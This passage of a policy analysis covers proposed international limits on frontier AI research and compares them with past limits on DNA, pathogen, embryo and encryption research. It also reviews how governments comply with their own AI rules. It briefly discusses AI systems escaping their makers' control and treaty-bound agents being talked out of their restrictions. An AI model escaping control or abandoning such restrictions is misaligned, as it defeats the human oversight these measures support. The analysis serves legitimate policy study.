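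Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, so it needs neither certain retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They draw the red line at a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without people. They say that protecting a project against attack would slow it down even if no attack came. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. Nobody has taken down the power grid of the United States, which has said that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons but has not specified how devastating the attack would have to be.

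But that example supports their critics at least as much. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy as a reason China might not dare to attack an American data centre. If vague nuclear threats protect the power grid, they may protect AI projects too. Threats of sabotage are most believable when the measures are mild. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out that stealing a rival's model also narrows the gap, and that great powers already steal from each other without going to war. But theft doesn't enforce a limit, since it leaves two countries with the dangerous model instead of one.

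MAIM also requires each state to leave its AI projects open to attack, but every company and army has reasons to protect them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a government with weak AI but many nuclear weapons, such as Russia's, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals. But they blame the AI race for this danger and think MAIM would reduce it.

Other RAND researchers instead want to lower the stakes of the AI race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage as itself a danger, because it drives the race. They propose making AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly favours mutual restraint and resilience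 over threats of preventive war. If a state could survive coming second, it would have less reason to break a limit. But resilience would not contain a system that escaped its makers' control, which is what MIRI fears most.

### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes a way to make treaty breaches harder to carry out. States would build their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. The agents would read the treaty's text and apply it to each task. They would refuse an order to attack a protected network or to take part in AI research moving too fast for people to control.

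If AI systems come to do most AI research, agents that refuse forbidden work could help a good deal in enforcing a limit on that research. A laboratory whose agents refused would have to fall back on human scientists, who are slower and might reveal the work. The paper also suggests that this method might need less intrusive monitoring than checking everything a government tells its agents to do.

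However, the same government builds the agents. It could retrain them or keep a second set without the restriction, and its rival would need access to the models and the chips to find out. Under the proposal, states would therefore have to verify which agents are running instead of what the agents do. The paper focuses on state-deployed agents and leaves private companies for later work, although companies do most frontier research. It also assumes that developers can make an agent reliably obey a text, even when its user tries to talk it out of doing so. Present methods don't ensure this, and if they did, one of the main reasons for limiting AI research would be weaker.

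### Do limits bind open societies more?

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that AI agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They say that governments cheat when their security is at stake, and that limits on American AI would let China catch up with or overtake the United States. They also argue that monitoring worked for nuclear weapons because the materials were scarce and bulky, whereas no government or company would open its models and code to a rival.

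This argument has some merit. Lawfare describes how courts, journalists, researchers and local communities influence American AI policy, whereas the Chinese state suppresses dissent, so a secret breach would be easier to expose in America. But "never" is too strong. The Soviet Union destroyed its medium-range missiles while American inspectors watched. McBride and Thierer's own evidence is that China refused to endorse a non-binding text on military AI, and a government that planned to ignore whatever it signed would have had little reason to refuse. Openness also doesn't stop an American president from publicly leaving an agreement, which is how the United States has usually escaped its limits.

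The imbalance is a good reason to insist on inspections and to distrust unverified promises. Wagman argues that the two sides don't need to trust each other if cheating is "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Detection looks achievable for large training runs, but the record of penalizing great powers is poor.

### China's internal politics

A treaty might also fail inside China even if the country's leaders meant to keep it. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines how *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would fare under China's system of government. The plan begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and relies on independent regulators, which China does not have. Local officials, whose careers depend on growth, might protect a prized laboratory from inspection. During a national campaign against smog that began in 2013, authorities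 in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors. Companies might train several models below the limit and combine them. The national leadership might also drop the treaty once China could make enough advanced chips itself.

The essay also offers remedies. The smog figures improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams past the local authorities, much as happened with the banned gas CFC-11. China's civil nuclear industry has a good safety record without independent regulators, because competent agencies inside party-led ministries work with international inspectors. Communist Party committees already sit inside technology firms and could enforce a limit if the leadership wanted one. So the obstacles below the national leadership look manageable for a determined government that lets inspectors in.

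That leaves the Chinese leadership's own intentions. In 2025 Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic AI risks secured a national AI safety body. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a significant victory for them, but warned that the body's work would have to compete with Beijing's focus on development. The body's existence shows that the fear on which MIRI's argument depends gets some attention in China, but not that it would outweigh the desire for growth or the rivalry with America.

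American politics could also defeat a treaty, and *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests that the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the bigger obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that much of the leadership of American agencies changes every four years. It argues that an endorsement by the two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can test models, define thresholds and authorise the next step.

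## How have earlier limits on scientific research worked?

Each country that joined an AI treaty would have to turn it into rules for its own scientists, and governments have written such rules before. Four well-documented cases are the limits on splicing DNA, making pathogens more dangerous, editing human embryos and publishing strong encryption. In the first two, the American government paid for most of the work it wanted to limit, so it could enforce its rules by threatening to withdraw funding. It has much less financial power over AI companies.

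### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer spliced foreign DNA into a bacterium, which copied the DNA each time it divided. Paul Berg of Stanford had already put off a plan to join DNA from a monkey virus, known to cause tumours in hamsters, to DNA that could multiply in a common gut bacterium. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into them. No law backed the request, but no scientist is known to have ignored it.

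This pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people from more than a dozen countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment and sorted the rest into four levels of laboratory security. Riskier work also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Committees at each university checked the work, and the NIH could withdraw its grants from anyone who broke the rules.

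Early in 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. The public learned of the violation about half a year later from the journal *Science*. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Italy and Israel without the approval he needed at home. The NIH took away some of his grants.

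The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene needed a maximum-security laboratory and had to borrow one at Porton Down, a British military site. Genentech, a new Californian company, and its partners made human insulin first. They built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines barely restricted. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered more than a dozen bills to cover private work but passed none.

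By then the fears were fading. At a 1977 meeting, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of bacteria could not become an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists then put the whole DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and fed them to mice, which did not catch the virus. The NIH loosened the rules from January 1979, and within about three years most experiments needed no federal approval.

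The guidelines are still in force and cover all of an institution's research, including projects the NIH does not fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). A university that wants even one relevant grant must therefore supervise all of its work with recombinant DNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the nearly fifty-year-old guidelines with a policy on all biohazards. Compliance would remain a condition of funding, and each institution would have to give a written assurance valid for four years, according to an NIH comparison (2026).

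Asilomar shows that scientists can agree on restraint quickly, and people who want scientists to limit AI research often cite it. But the full pause lasted only a few months, and the rules that followed let most of the scientists continue their work with more precautions. Soviet scientists also attended, while their government was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

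In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Its supporters hope to recognise dangerous mutations before they appear in nature, while critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

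In the summer of 2014, a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in an NIH storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. The NIH found 21 projects subject to the pause, according to *High-Risk Research*, a January 2023 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The NIH later let about half of them resume.

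The pause also affected safer work. Virologists told Undark that the government had held up studies of ordinary seasonal flu (*The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, 2024). Scientific American reported at the time that even Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who had joined a campaign for closer scrutiny of the experiments, called the plan "a knee-jerk reaction".

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a review panel whose advice was not binding. The department's agencies, including the NIH, were supposed to send the panel any proposal likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the NIH had referred only four projects by July 2025. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding.

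Four referrals in more than seven years could mean that the NIH was lenient or that there was little research of this kind to refer. Undark quotes an estimate that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the riskiest experiments, which makes the low number less surprising. But the agency that wanted to fund the work also decided whether the panel would see it, and the government published too little about its decisions for outsiders to judge them. The process could also be very slow. One team applied in February 2022 for money to study mutations in the virus that causes Covid-19 and was refused in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed.

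The most disputed project was at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where scientists put the spike proteins of other coronaviruses into a bat virus. The NIH helped fund the work through an American non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. It concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 rules covered the work, and critics still dispute this. The NIH later asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks but did not get them. In response, the health department barred the institute from American funding for ten years in 2023. But the institute had received only about $600,000 of this money over five years and lost little by refusing, so funding conditions gave the United States very weak leverage over a laboratory backed by another great power.

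### The 2025 order and the rule that replaced it

A stricter American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and told agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. He also asked for a strategy on privately funded research, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

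The science office missed the 2 September 2025 deadline and an August deadline for rules on synthetic DNA (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). The NIH did suspend funding for 40 projects in July, but many involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a biologist who has long opposed this research, accused NIH staff of nullifying the order by leaving their own projects off the list. He may be right, but the order's definition was also loose enough that officials could honestly disagree about what it covered.

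The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding experiments that have a substantial risk of making a pathogen more harmful in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously damage society. A single body reviews borderline projects for all the agencies. This removes part of the old conflict of interest, but the agencies set up the body and still make the final decision.

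Most of the checking begins with the scientists applying for grants, who must each state in writing whether the proposed work is dangerous. The university must certify the answer. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, so a false "no" would have at most a 25% chance of being audited if the body chose at random. An offender can lose current grants and all federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

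The policy also makes compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act. This law lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who lied to obtain money, and gives insiders who report the lie a share of the recovery. A laboratory technician could earn a large reward for exposing a false certificate. A limit on AI could include the same provision for any company with federal contracts.

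An institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute, and it leaves private work to a committee. It also does not restrict most purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents.

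The policy also set deadlines of October 2026 for the review body, November for guidance from the agencies and January 2027 for universities to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the new review system exists. Biologists disagree about what will follow. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, in a public statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who wants tighter controls, thinks the outcome could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

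### Editing human embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Chinese health rules from 2003 already banned fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but the maximum fine for a clinic was 30,000 yuan, about $4,000. An ethics committee was supposed to check such trials, and investigators later found that He had forged its approval.

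A journalist for *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a public register and broke the story just before He announced the experiment himself. The government had not discovered it, and several American scientists who knew about He's plans had not reported them to the Chinese authorities.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues. No law made embryo editing a crime, so prosecutors charged them with practising medicine without a licence. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting an edited embryo. The government enforced a limit it cared about against one of its own scientists, but only after three children had been born from edited embryos, the third in 2019. Punishing someone after they had trained a dangerous AI system might come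 too late to prevent harm.

In 2019, the Moscow biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry said this would be premature, and he did not go ahead. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its yearly budget laws to forbid the drug regulator to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Such a trial is illegal without the regulator's permission. The ban covers private clinics as well as federally funded ones, but Congress has to renew it every year. It doesn't stop private laboratories from editing embryos that they will not implant, and in 2025 the start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

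All three great powers have thus held back from the same use of a technology without a treaty between them. No other edited births were reported in the six years after He's announcement. But few parents want an edited child when clinics can usually avoid inherited disease by choosing among embryos, and none of the three governments expects edited children to give it power over its rivals.

### Encryption

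Until the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Anyone could use it inside the United States, but exporting it required a licence. The government generally approved mass-market software for export only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has about 72,000 trillion.

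Faster computers soon undermined the limit. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to test roughly 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate he could try every 40-bit key in 11 hours, but trying every 56-bit key would take 82 years. Eighteen months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. That September, the government announced it would generally allow 56-bit exports. The legal threshold had lagged behind the technology, as a fixed cap on AI training would if methods kept improving.

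Copying undermined the limit as well. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which quickly spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code in books, took them to Europe and scanned them. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American software companies were losing sales, while foreign customers could get strong encryption anyway.

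In January 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most of the controls. Companies could sell consumer products with encryption keys of any length to most of the world after one technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. But the old limit left some damage. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak 40-bit-era encryption, which their software still supported.

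### Can a government stop scientists from publishing?

The encryption rules also restricted what scientists could publish. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to post the code of an encryption method online, and the State Department told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that code was speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system was an unlawful "prior restraint", meaning censorship before publication. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. But the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened the export rules before the court could decide it. In a separate case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules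 were lawful.

The First Amendment does not fully protect code. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the order concerned what the program did and not the ideas it expressed. An American ban on publishing a method for training AI would therefore be hard to defend in court. A ban on releasing a dangerous finished model would be somewhat easier to defend, and a cap on running the training itself would be the easiest, because it restricts an activity.

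The US government can classify its own research and attach conditions to its funding, but these powers have limits. In 1991 a federal judge struck down an NIH contract clause that let officials block Stanford from publishing early results on an artificial heart. When Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish their flu experiments, an American advisory board could only recommend what the journals should leave out. It first asked for cuts and then, in 2012, voted for full publication. The Dutch government had more power. It required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before he sent his paper to the journal, and it granted the licence.

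Scientists in China and Russia have no comparable protection in court, so their governments could enforce a ban on publication more easily. A treaty that relied on secrecy would therefore be easiest to challenge in the United States. Such challenges matter less at the leading American AI companies, which already keep their best methods secret.

### How similar is AI research?

The entries for the number of people and for commercial value are rough.

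| | Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Dangerous pathogens | Embryo editing | Encryption, 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Government | Mostly government | Mixed | Companies, universities, volunteers | Companies |
| Who could do it | Hundreds of laboratories | About a dozen laboratories for the riskiest work | A small number of specialists with a fertility clinic | Thousands of programmers | A few companies with about 5,000 technical staff |
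| Commercial value | Low at first, then high | Low | Low | High | Very high |
| Ease of copying | Moderate | Hard | Moderate | Very easy | Very easy for code and finished models, hard for large training runs |
| Visibility | Low | Low outside known laboratories | Low until a birth | Low | High for large training runs, low for ideas |

The biological cases are least useful as models where they rely on funding. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's parent company, one of the four, spent about $90 billion on capital projects that year, or roughly $250 million a day, so losing the contract would have little effect on it. Grant conditions could still restrain university researchers, and they would work well in Russia, where the state owns just over half of Sberbank, the country's leading AI developer. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic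 nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) proposes that large economies require safety checks on DNA synthesis as a condition of access to their markets. A similar requirement would put more pressure on AI companies than grants could, because they need customers, but the United States and China each have a home market large enough to support their own developers.

The number of people involved looks more favourable for enforcement. Frontier training is concentrated in a few companies that inspectors could identify, much as the riskiest virology is concentrated in a few laboratories. Research on new methods is more like encryption, because far more people can do it with ordinary equipment.

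Limits seem much less likely to last when the restricted technology is commercially valuable. The government gave up its encryption controls when they were costing American companies sales, and the recombinant DNA rules loosened just as companies were beginning to see profits. The restrictions on pathogens and edited embryos are still in force, and few companies have much to lose from them. Four cases are too few to separate this from other causes, especially since the evidence also showed that most recombinant DNA work was safe. But frontier AI is worth far more to its developers than any of these technologies was when governments restricted it, so limits on it would face much stronger lobbying.

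Encryption is the closest precedent for AI in how easily it can be copied. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no government can recall it, just as none could recall PGP. But training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which can't be sent over the internet. A large data centre is also easier to see than a virology experiment or a fertility clinic's work, so in this respect a cap on training, though not a ban on AI research, should be easier to enforce than any of the four earlier limits.

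Scientists could also settle the argument over recombinant DNA safely. They could put a virus into weakened bacteria, feed the bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory and see what happened, and the rules became looser or stricter depending on the results. Developers can test today's AI models in a similar way. But tests on a weaker model may not show how a much more capable one would behave, and the limit would forbid building the more capable one to find out.

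## Do governments follow the AI rules they write for themselves?

A treaty on AI would require each government to control its own ministries, armies and intelligence services as well as its companies. Many governments already have rules for their own use of AI, which are much easier to follow than a limit on research would be. Most only require an agency to list its AI systems, put an official in charge or test a system before relying on it. The best evidence on whether agencies comply comes from the United States, where auditors, courts and outside researchers can all check, so American failures are also better known than those of other countries.

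### Three early American mandates

In 2019 and 2020 President Trump signed two executive orders on AI, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act. One order promoted American AI research, the other directed agencies to use AI in a trustworthy way, and the Act called for guidance and more expert staff. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, split the three mandates into 45 requirements and looked for public evidence that anyone had carried out each one. Where a requirement was vague, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

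By November 2022, agencies were confirmed to have met about 27% of the requirements. They had missed the deadline for another 16%, and there was too little public evidence to judge the remaining 58%, so the share they had met could be anywhere between 27% and about 84%. Agencies had met none of the Act's four requirements that carried a deadline. One of these told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021. Other agencies had to publish plans for following this guidance, which they could not do until OMB issued it.

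The first order also told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Of the 41 agencies it probably covered, five published one. The health department listed 11 laws it could use and four actions it intended to take, while the energy department wrote "None" in every section.

The second order required most civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Lawrence and colleagues found none for 168 of 220 agencies. Many of these may not have used AI, so the researchers also checked 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using it, and 23 of those had published no inventory. The entries for Customs and Border Protection left out its face recognition system for travellers. The agency already had a public website about that system, so it was probably not trying to hide it.

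Part of the trouble was that agencies did not know what the White House wanted. The orders did not list the agencies they covered, and when Lawrence and colleagues asked which ones had to write plans, nobody told them. OMB later admitted problems with the inventories, according to *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*, an article in FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. The National Archives did not announce that it would publish its inventory until FedScoop asked about it. At least eight other agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the Stanford researchers released their findings, so some agencies could evidently have complied sooner if somebody had been checking.

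### More plans, but often vague ones

Auditors at the GAO, which works for Congress, examined the AI inventories of 20 large agencies in December 2023. Five were complete, and 15 had gaps or errors. The auditors made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, and that 94 AI requirements were then in force across the government. OMB, which is supposed to make the other agencies comply, declined to meet the auditors for that report.

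Compliance improved under President Biden, whose 2023 order came with more detailed instructions. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, checked 266 agencies in October 2024. Only 30% had met the requirement to publicly name a chief AI officer, but 33 of the 35 largest had. Thirty of those 35 had published either a plan for following the rules or a statement that they did not use AI. Nineteen of the 24 main departments and agencies met the deadline for publishing these documents, and the other five were a few weeks late.

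The new officers had little time or money for the job. Nearly nine in ten already held another post, such as chief information officer. About two-thirds of agencies requested no specific funding for AI in their 2025 budgets. The rest, excluding the Pentagon, requested an average of $270,000 to run the officer's office. The Pentagon requested $435 million for a much larger operation.

Agencies could also publish a plan without deciding very much. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, looked for plans from 50 agencies on behalf of EPIC, an American privacy group, and found 31. When OMB asked about barriers to responsible AI use, the Securities and Exchange Commission answered that it planned to set up a working group to identify them. The Social Security Administration's plan left out Insight, a tool that checks disability benefit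 decisions for possible errors. In an earlier survey by the agency's inspector general, a fifth of the staff who used Insight reported problems with its accuracy. EPIC campaigns for stricter rules, but anyone can check these examples against the plans.

### Thirteen requirements that agencies met

The GAO also checked 13 management and hiring requirements in Biden's AI order, all due by the end of March 2024. It found that agencies had met every one, according to Government Executive's *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says*.

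These requirements applied to only six bodies, most of them within the White House or close to it. Each could finish its task by producing something such as guidance, a list of the most urgent jobs to fill or a web page for applicants, and none had to test a working system or turn one off. The president had also issued the order only five months earlier and wanted to announce progress. By contrast, Trump had signed the order on inventories in the last weeks of his first term, when agencies had reason to doubt that the next president would care about it.

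Deadlines probably helped too, but they can't be the whole explanation, because agencies had missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act. A government that joined an AI treaty could probably set up a national office on time. Getting every military laboratory to report its training runs would be more like compiling the inventories, because hundreds of separate offices would have to disclose information about themselves.

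### The 2025 rules for high-impact systems

In April 2025 OMB replaced Biden's instructions but kept many of the safeguards. The new rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators and give people a way to appeal. OMB told agencies to do this by 3 April 2026 or stop using the systems.

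FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what journalists found when they contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguards for 90 working systems. The labor department said it had paused or ended any AI use that fell short of the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper protections, but its own inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review. The justice, commerce, transportation, health and homeland security departments had posted no update. Homeland Security was using an app that identifies people from photographs its agents take. Government shutdowns had interrupted the department's work, but it had a year's notice.

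In OMB's combined inventory for 2025, agencies reported 3,611 AI uses and classed 445 as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found that agencies reported a completed impact assessment for 37 of the 445 and an established appeal process for 16. For each safeguard it counted, agencies left the entry blank for about 71% of the high-impact systems.

Those figures make compliance look worse than it was. Agencies need not have the safeguards ready while a system is still in development, and they had already retired some systems. Veterans Affairs, for example, had 215 high-impact entries in the file, but its April update listed only 90 in use. Agencies may also have done work they did not report. The FBI is a clearer case because its high-impact systems were already in use, and FedScoop reported that in January 2026 it had not completed the required safeguards for any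 of them. That was not yet a breach, since the deadline was more than two months away.

An agency can also comply by changing a system's label. The energy department reclassified two high-impact systems in April, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact but the agencies had decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many said the AI was not the "principal basis" of any decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on Biden's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge when a system advises a person who then decides. Some of the 110 decisions may be reasonable, but the agencies were classifying systems they wanted to use.

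Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The update filled in most of the missing safeguards and raised one airport screening tool to high-impact. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity check for travellers without explanation and erased the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", a category largely exempt from the rules, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also retired a tool that since 2019 had scored migrants on how likely they were to abscond. The rules may have contributed to that decision, but we can't tell from the inventory alone.

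In September 2026 Homeland Security went further and gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the list of banned uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, quotes a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology who objects that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but within those limits the department could now do something the directive forbids and still comply with it.

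### Britain and the European Union

Britain has a public register for algorithms that help officials make decisions about people or that deal with the public directly. In February 2024 the government made the register compulsory for central departments. That November *The Guardian* reported that no department had added an entry since. By January 2025 the register had 33 entries, according to a parliamentary committee. National auditors had found 74 uses of AI across 32 public bodies in a 2023 survey. The survey and the register don't cover exactly the same systems, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and a department that ignores it faces no penalty.

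The European Union's AI Act has the force of law, and it gave the 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it. Most missed the deadline. Denmark passed its law in time and Italy followed in September, while Germany, which had changed governments that spring, still had only a draft. Spain had opened a special AI agency in 2024 but had not finished the law that would give it full powers. The Act's bans on uses such as social scoring had applied since February 2025, but in several countries no authority could yet fine anyone for violating them.

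The European Commission supervises the most capable general-purpose models itself, so the national delays did not affect that part of the Act. But the Commission was also late, publishing the code of practice for the makers of these models on 10 July 2025 when the Act required it by 2 May.

The Commission can take a slow member state to the EU's Court of Justice, but this takes time. Under an earlier law on online platforms, states had to name their regulators by February 2024. The Commission sued five of them in May 2025, fifteen months after the deadline. Several EU governments were therefore late with the simple task of choosing a regulator, even though they have accepted a court above them. The United States, China and Russia have not accepted such a court for AI.

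### What outsiders can see in China and Russia

China has had a national register of algorithms since 2022, but it covers companies that serve the public. China has no public inventory of AI used by its ministries or police. In October 2025 the government told agencies to use large AI models as assistants and to keep people responsible for decisions. Nobody outside the state can measure how many agencies comply.

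Outsiders mostly have to judge compliance from purchasing records and leaks. In 2020 the magazine *ChinaFile* analysed about 76,000 government notices for surveillance purchases, which show what local authorities wanted to buy but not how they used it. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be a Shanghai police database on about a billion people. Security researchers found that it had been open on the internet for more than a year, even though a data security law that took effect in 2021 also applied to state bodies. The leak is good evidence of one very large failure, but it doesn't show how typical that failure was.

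Russia publishes no comparable inventory either, and the most useful evidence comes from a case at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2019 Moscow police used face recognition to find Nikolai Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The court ruled in July 2023 that this had violated his rights and that Russian law lacked proper safeguards. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the body behind the court, in 2022 and does not carry out such rulings. Data from Moscow's cameras has also been for sale. In 2020 a volunteer for a Russian digital rights group paid an anonymous seller about $200 for a report on her own movements.

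The lack of audits makes it impossible to tell whether Chinese and Russian agencies follow their AI rules more or less often than American agencies follow theirs. It also gives a treaty partner another reason to insist on inspectors.

### Armies and intelligence services

The agencies whose use of AI would worry a rival most are usually outside these rules.

| Rule | What it leaves out | What still applies |
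|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them | The Act covers a system again if someone also uses it for another purpose, such as ordinary policing |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence; states also need not apply it to protecting their national security | Security work must still respect international law and democratic institutions |
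| American inventories and OMB's 2025 rules | The Defense Department and intelligence agencies need not publish inventories; the safeguards do not cover national security systems | Separate presidential and departmental rules |

Governments have some good reasons for these exemptions. A public list of an intelligence agency's AI tools would help the people it watches. But secrecy only justifies keeping the information from the public, and auditors with security clearance could still check it. Congress has required some checks of this kind. For instance, the Justice Department's inspector general audited how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office were following AI rules for intelligence agencies. The inspector general found that both were at an early stage, though the FBI had written a policy and made an inventory.

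The separate rules can also be demanding. In October 2024, Biden's administration forbade national security agencies to use AI in certain ways, such as to remove human control from a decision to launch nuclear weapons. President Trump's June 2026 memo has a different emphasis, calling for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of frontier models against foreign adversaries, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

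The Pentagon has had its own directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not specify what is appropriate for each weapon. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack, though people often think it does.

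A military service needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before developing most new weapons of this kind, and high-level approval again before fielding them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend a ship or base against a sudden attack while a person supervises. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, but lawyers must still examine the weapon.

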